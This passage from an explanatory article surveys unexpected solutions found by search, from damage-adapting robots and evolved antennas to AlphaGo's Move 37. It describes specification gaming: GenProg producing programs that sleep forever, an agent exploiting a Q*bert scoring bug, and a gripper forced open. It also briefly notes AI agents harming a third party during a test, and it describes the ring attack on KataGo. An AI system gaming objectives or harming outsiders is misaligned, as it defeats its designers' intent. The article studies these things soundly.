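where $k$ measures how similar the two gaits are, from 0 to 1, and $\sigma^2$ is a small allowance for measurement noise (0.001 here). If a gait promised 0.40 metres per second but reached only 0.10, another gait with a similarity of 0.5 and a simulated speed of 0.35 drops to about 0.20. A single trial can thus rule out a whole family of gaits. The robot also favours gaits with uncertain predictions slightly, so that it doesn't settle too early.

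The robot never works out which part is broken. Its collection comes entirely from simulations of an undamaged robot, yet it usually contains a gait that works. Cully and colleagues ran 40 tests in each of six conditions on the real robot:

| Condition | Hand-designed tripod gait | Median after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
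| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 m/s | 0.30 m/s |

With damaged, unpowered or missing legs, the robot took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials to recover, but one run in twenty took longer than 134 seconds.

The variety of gaits seems to matter more than the way of choosing among them. In simulated tests with a leg missing, the full method reached 0.26 metres per second after 17 trials. Picking gaits from the collection at random reached 0.21. The same kind of statistical search reached only 0.04 when it worked without the collection, directly on the 36 numbers that define a gait.

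Cully and colleagues also tested an eight-joint arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. They ran it 15 times with each of 14 kinds of damage. With 12 kinds, it got within 5 centimetres of the centre of the bin in every run. With the other two, it succeeded in 60% and 80% of runs because the postures it needed were not in its collection.

### A gripper that wasn't supposed to open

Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to search for ways a robot arm could move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box clumsily. According to Lehman and colleagues, the arm instead pushed the box towards its own base, then swept the gripper across the table so fast that the box forced the fingers open and got stuck between them. The arm could then carry the box almost anywhere.

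Lehman and colleagues don't say whether anyone tried this on a real arm, where the blow might break the gripper. If it works, it would be a valid and very useful discovery for someone whose robot has a jammed gripper. But someone who disabled the gripper to stop the robot from picking things up would have a serious problem, because the robot would be exploiting a loophole in the objective.

David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen found something similar by accident while evolving controllers for a simulated arm called OSCAR-6. Training suddenly took five times as long because a change to the simulator had disabled the main motor, which turned the arm towards its target. The evolved controllers still reached the target by turning the elbow slowly away and whipping it back, which swung the whole robot round a little each time. This unexpected behaviour was useful both as a method of coping with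 a dead motor and as a sign that the simulator had a bug.

### Tables, antennas and quantum experiments

In the 1990s, professional designers told Peter Bentley that a computer couldn't invent even a table. He wrote a program that evolved shapes from simple building blocks and rewarded a flat top, stability under a load and low weight. It produced several kinds of table, including one with a small, heavy base. Lehman and colleagues report that one of the designs was built and used for nearly two decades.

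An antenna has stricter requirements. For NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, which launched three small satellites in 2006, Gregory Hornby, Jason Lohn, Derek Linden and colleagues evolved an antenna from bent pieces of wire. It looks like a mangled paper clip. A contractor had designed a conventional antenna, a helix of four wires, for the same job. Engineers mounted the antennas in pairs on a mock-up of the spacecraft and measured their efficiency, the share of the power that they radiated instead of losing:

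| Pair of antennas | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Two conventional | 38% |
| One conventional, one evolved | 80% |
| Two evolved | 93% |

When the planned orbit changed, the team evolved a new version in about a month. The measurements compare the evolved antenna with only one conventional design, so another engineer's design might have come closer to its performance. But the antennas were measured on real hardware, so the advantage can't have come from a simulator exploit.

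Mario Krenn's software designs experiments in quantum optics, which send particles of light through crystals, mirrors and beam splitters. His early program MELVIN combined these parts at random, calculated the resulting quantum state and kept the arrangements that produced the state he wanted. One solution used overlapping light paths in a way Krenn had not considered, and his group turned it into a general method for linking the states of particles. Dharna and colleagues cite his work as an example of experiments that people first dismissed as impossible and later validated.

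### Move 37

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game shocked the experts. David Silver, who led the project, recalls in an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues that some thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. The move was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing one. Go players learn to use it only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. The move turned out to be excellent, and AlphaGo won the game.

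A later program, AlphaGo Zero, found new ideas repeatedly, so they are less likely to be flukes than a single move. It learned by playing against itself, without records of human games. Over 40 days of training, it rediscovered the standard corner openings that people had developed over thousands of years, then abandoned some of them for its own variations, which Silver says professionals now study and use. He describes the process as millions of "micro discoveries" stacked on top of one another, which is also how a search reaches an exploit.

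A Go program can practise in a perfect simulator because a computer can reproduce the rules of Go exactly. A strategy that wins in the simulator also wins on a real board against the same replies, so Go is one of the safest settings in which to trust a strange strategy. Even so, AlphaGo lost the fourth game to Lee Sedol after responding badly to an unexpected move.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

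In results published in 2023, a group that included Tony Wang and Adam Gleave showed that this kind of weakness can be severe. They trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any person. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, even though amateurs could easily beat the opponent.

The main trick against KataGo is to let it build a ring of stones around a small group and then surround the ring. KataGo doesn't respond until it is too late to save the ring. People can learn the trick and use it without a computer's help.

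KataGo had mostly trained against versions of itself. Let $W(\pi, o)$ be the chance that policy $\pi$ beats opponent $o$. Training of this kind raises the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim D}\left[W(\pi,o)\right],$$

where $D$ is the range of opponents met in training. An adversary looks for the opponent that gives the minimum, $\min_o W(\pi,o)$. The average can be very close to 1 while the minimum is close to 0. Go has about $2 \times 10^{170}$ legal positions, and games between strong copies of one program reach a minute and very unrepresentative share of them.

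In 2024, Tom Tseng, Gleave and colleagues tested three defences. They trained KataGo on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, trained it repeatedly against new adversaries, and replaced its neural network with one of a different design. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an adversary newly trained to beat the defended program. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

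AlphaGo and KataGo are nevertheless strong players. Move 37 was a good move regardless of how KataGo performs, and KataGo still beats every person who plays it normally. But a brilliant solution in one situation is weak evidence of how a system will perform in situations that training never covered, even when the simulator has no errors.

### Four conditions

These successes and failures suggest four conditions under which an unexpected solution helps:

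1. The effect it relies on exists where the policy will run.
2. The objective covers what people care about.
3. People can check the solution before it matters.
4. They can afford a failure.

Dharna and colleagues recommend a similar approach to using AI in scientific discovery: well-scoped objectives, rigorous verification and human scientific judgement. Their list leaves out how serious a failure would be, perhaps because a failed laboratory experiment usually has minor consequences.

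### Whether the effect exists

The evolved antenna met this condition because radio waves around a bent wire behave in orbit much as they do in a good simulation. Thompson's evolved circuit did not meet it on any chip except the one it evolved on. Where the policy will run also matters. Box surfing relied on a force that doesn't exist in reality, but an agent that only plays that game of hide-and-seek can keep using it.

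A simulation can be badly wrong in places, as long as it is accurate about what the chosen solution relies on. Cully and colleagues' robot had a damaged leg, but its gaits came from a simulation in which all six legs worked. The gait it finally chose didn't rely much on the damaged leg.

KataGo shows that the condition needs to cover every situation the policy may face. Its method for judging whether a group of stones was safe worked in ordinary games but failed when an opponent built a ring.

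### Whether the objective is complete

Bentley's three requirements left out a lot, such as what a table should look like, but they covered enough to produce one that people used. The rule that researchers set for GenProg, a program that repairs software, did not cover enough. They wanted the repaired programs to finish, so they limited processor time to prevent endless calculations, but GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time.

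An objective can also be complete for one purpose and incomplete for another. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved an agent to play the Atari game *Q\*bert*. The agent completed the first level in an odd sequence, after which the game kept awarding points instead of moving on. It scored nearly a million, compared with a previous best of around 24,000. Lehman and colleagues report that even the game's original developers hadn't known about the bug. The discovery is valuable to someone who wants the highest score, but it makes the score worthless for comparing how well different algorithms learn to play.

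An incomplete objective can be enough when there is a good way to check the results. Cully and colleagues scored gaits only on speed and still got gaits that worked. People could watch the real robot and reject any gait that was unacceptable.

### Whether anyone can check it

Babak Hodjat's team evolved programs for a *multiplexer*, a device that uses some of its inputs as an address to select which other input to pass on. One solution had so few rules that the team assumed it was exploiting a bug in the scoring, but when they tested it on every possible input, it was always right. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the system evaluated them.

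A complete test like this is possible only for small problems. A multiplexer with $k$ address inputs has $2^k$ inputs to choose from, so the number of cases is

$$2^{\,k + 2^k}.$$

Checking every case means checking 2,048 for $k = 3$, about a million for $k = 4$ and about 137 billion for $k = 5$. Go has far too many positions to check this way, and KataGo had won an enormous number of games before anyone found the ring attack.

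In some tasks, a solution is much easier to check than to find. Measuring an antenna is quick, even though finding a good shape for it takes a long time. Physicists can check an experiment that a program proposes by building it, even if they don't understand how the program arrived at it. A policy for a walking robot is harder to check because it has to work on floors that nobody has tested.

Move 37 was safe to play, although it seems to contradict this condition, because the worst possible result was losing a game of Go. Nobody checked the move before AlphaGo played it, and several experts thought it was wrong.

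### Whether failure is affordable

Checking and affordable failure can partly replace each other. Suppose that an unexpected solution works with probability $p$ and then brings a gain $G$, that it otherwise causes a loss $L$, and that a check catches a fraction $c$ of the bad solutions without rejecting any good ones. Using the solutions that pass brings an average of

$$pG - (1-p)(1-c)L.$$

With $p = 0.9$, $G = 1$ and $L = 100$, the average without a check is $-9.1$. A check that catches 99% of bad solutions raises it to $+0.8$. If a failure loses only 1 point instead of 100, the average is $+0.8$ without a check.

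The formula treats a disaster as a large loss that later gains can offset, which is wrong if a failure kills someone or destroys the only spacecraft. People also rarely know $p$ or $c$ for a kind of behaviour they have never seen.

Failure does little harm to Cully and colleagues' robot, since a bad gait wastes about eight seconds and perhaps causes a fall. Feldt's evolved aircraft brake would have been catastrophic on a real aircraft carrier, but it did no harm because he checked it first. OpenAI's agents caused harm during what was supposed to be a test, and some of that harm fell on Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. So it matters who a failure harms, as well as how much harm it does.

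None of the four conditions is strictly necessary, because strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Meeting all four is not quite sufficient either, because a solution that does so today can fail later if the machine wears out or other people adapt to it. A team that keeps using an unexpected solution therefore has to keep checking it.

### The discoveries that constraints remove

Designers usually block exploits by forbidding certain behaviours, such as touching the ground with anything but the feet. That rule would stop a simulated robot from sliding on its belly where the floor is too slippery, but it would also prevent the elbow gait.

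How much this matters depends on how expensive testing is. Suppose a search produces 1,000 unexpected behaviours, of which 990 are exploits and 10 are valid discoveries. A constraint removes 95% of the exploits and half of the discoveries:

| | Exploits | Discoveries | Tests per discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the constraint | 990 | 10 | 100 |
| With the constraint | about 50 | 5 | about 11 |

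A team can skip the constraint and make all ten discoveries in a little over two hours if each test takes eight seconds. But if each test requires building a new aircraft part, the team would rather miss five discoveries than run hundreds of useless tests.

Ruling out behaviours by their effects tends to exclude fewer useful solutions than ruling them out by their appearance. Correcting the friction of the simulated floor removes the belly slide but keeps the elbow gait, if that gait works without the error. A rule that the robot must look as if it is walking normally removes both. But designers can correct only the errors they have found, so they often have to use the cruder rule about appearance.

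Requiring every step to be an improvement also constrains a search. Richard Lenski and colleagues evolved digital organisms that could gain a benefit by performing logical operations. The hardest operation was determining whether two 32-bit numbers were equal. About half of the populations evolved it. In several of these, harmful mutations occurred along the way, and in two cases a mutation halved fitness before a later one completed the operation. A search that rejected every harmful mutation would have ruled out those evolutionary paths, although it might have found others.

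### Searching widely and selecting afterwards

Designers can collect a large variety of behaviours during the search, including strange ones, and decide later which to keep. *Novelty search* is the most extreme form of this approach. It rewards a candidate for being different from earlier ones, not for progress towards a goal. Kenneth Stanley had the idea while using Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures by choosing the ones they like. He was breeding an alien face when its eyes moved down and began to look like wheels, and a few generations later he had a picture of a car. He would probably never have reached it by choosing whichever picture looked most like a car at each step.

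Kim, Coninx and Doncieux (2019), in *From exploration to control*, applied the idea to Baxter, a real robot whose arm has seven joints. A search in simulation first collected many different ways to throw a ball, each stored with the point where the ball crossed a target plane. To hit a particular point, the robot picks a throw that should reach it and tries it. If the ball misses, the program looks at similar throws in the collection and estimates how small changes to the motion shift the ball. Writing this relationship as a matrix $J$, it changes the motion by

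$$\Delta\theta = J^{+}\,(b_{\text{target}} - b_{\text{real}}),$$

where $b$ is the crossing point and $J^{+}$ is an approximate inverse of $J$. If the ball passes 10 centimetres too far left, and a small increase in one joint's speed moves it 5 centimetres right in simulation, the program doubles that increase. Kim and colleagues say that this typically takes only a few trials.

The correction works even if the simulator is wrong about where every throw lands, as long as it roughly predicts the effect of small changes. For this reason, Kim and colleagues object to methods such as the transferability approach, which would discard throws that miss at first but are easy to correct. But if a throw depends on a bug, the real ball won't respond to small changes as the simulator predicts, and the robot has to fall back on another throw from its collection.

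A wide search also collects exploits, and ranking the collection by simulated score puts them near the top. Cully and colleagues' method reduces the number of exploits the robot has to try by lowering the predicted scores of similar gaits after each failure. If the exploits were all very different, the robot would still have to try them one at a time.

The designers also still decide what counts as variety. The arm that dropped balls into a bin stored only one posture for each gripper position, chosen because its joints were bent by similar amounts. When certain joints broke, the arm needed postures that this rule had excluded. The choice mattered less for the walking robot. Cully and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the simulated tests with six measurements drawn at random from a list of 63.

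Newer versions collect several solutions for each of many tasks. *Multi-Task Multi-Behavior MAP-Elites* (2023) tested this on a humanoid robot recovering from faults, where it solved more tasks than three other methods and found twice as many solutions for each task it solved. With several solutions, a team can reject one that looks dangerous and still have another to use. However, someone has to identify the dangerous ones, and a collection of 13,000 gaits is far too large for anyone to watch in full.
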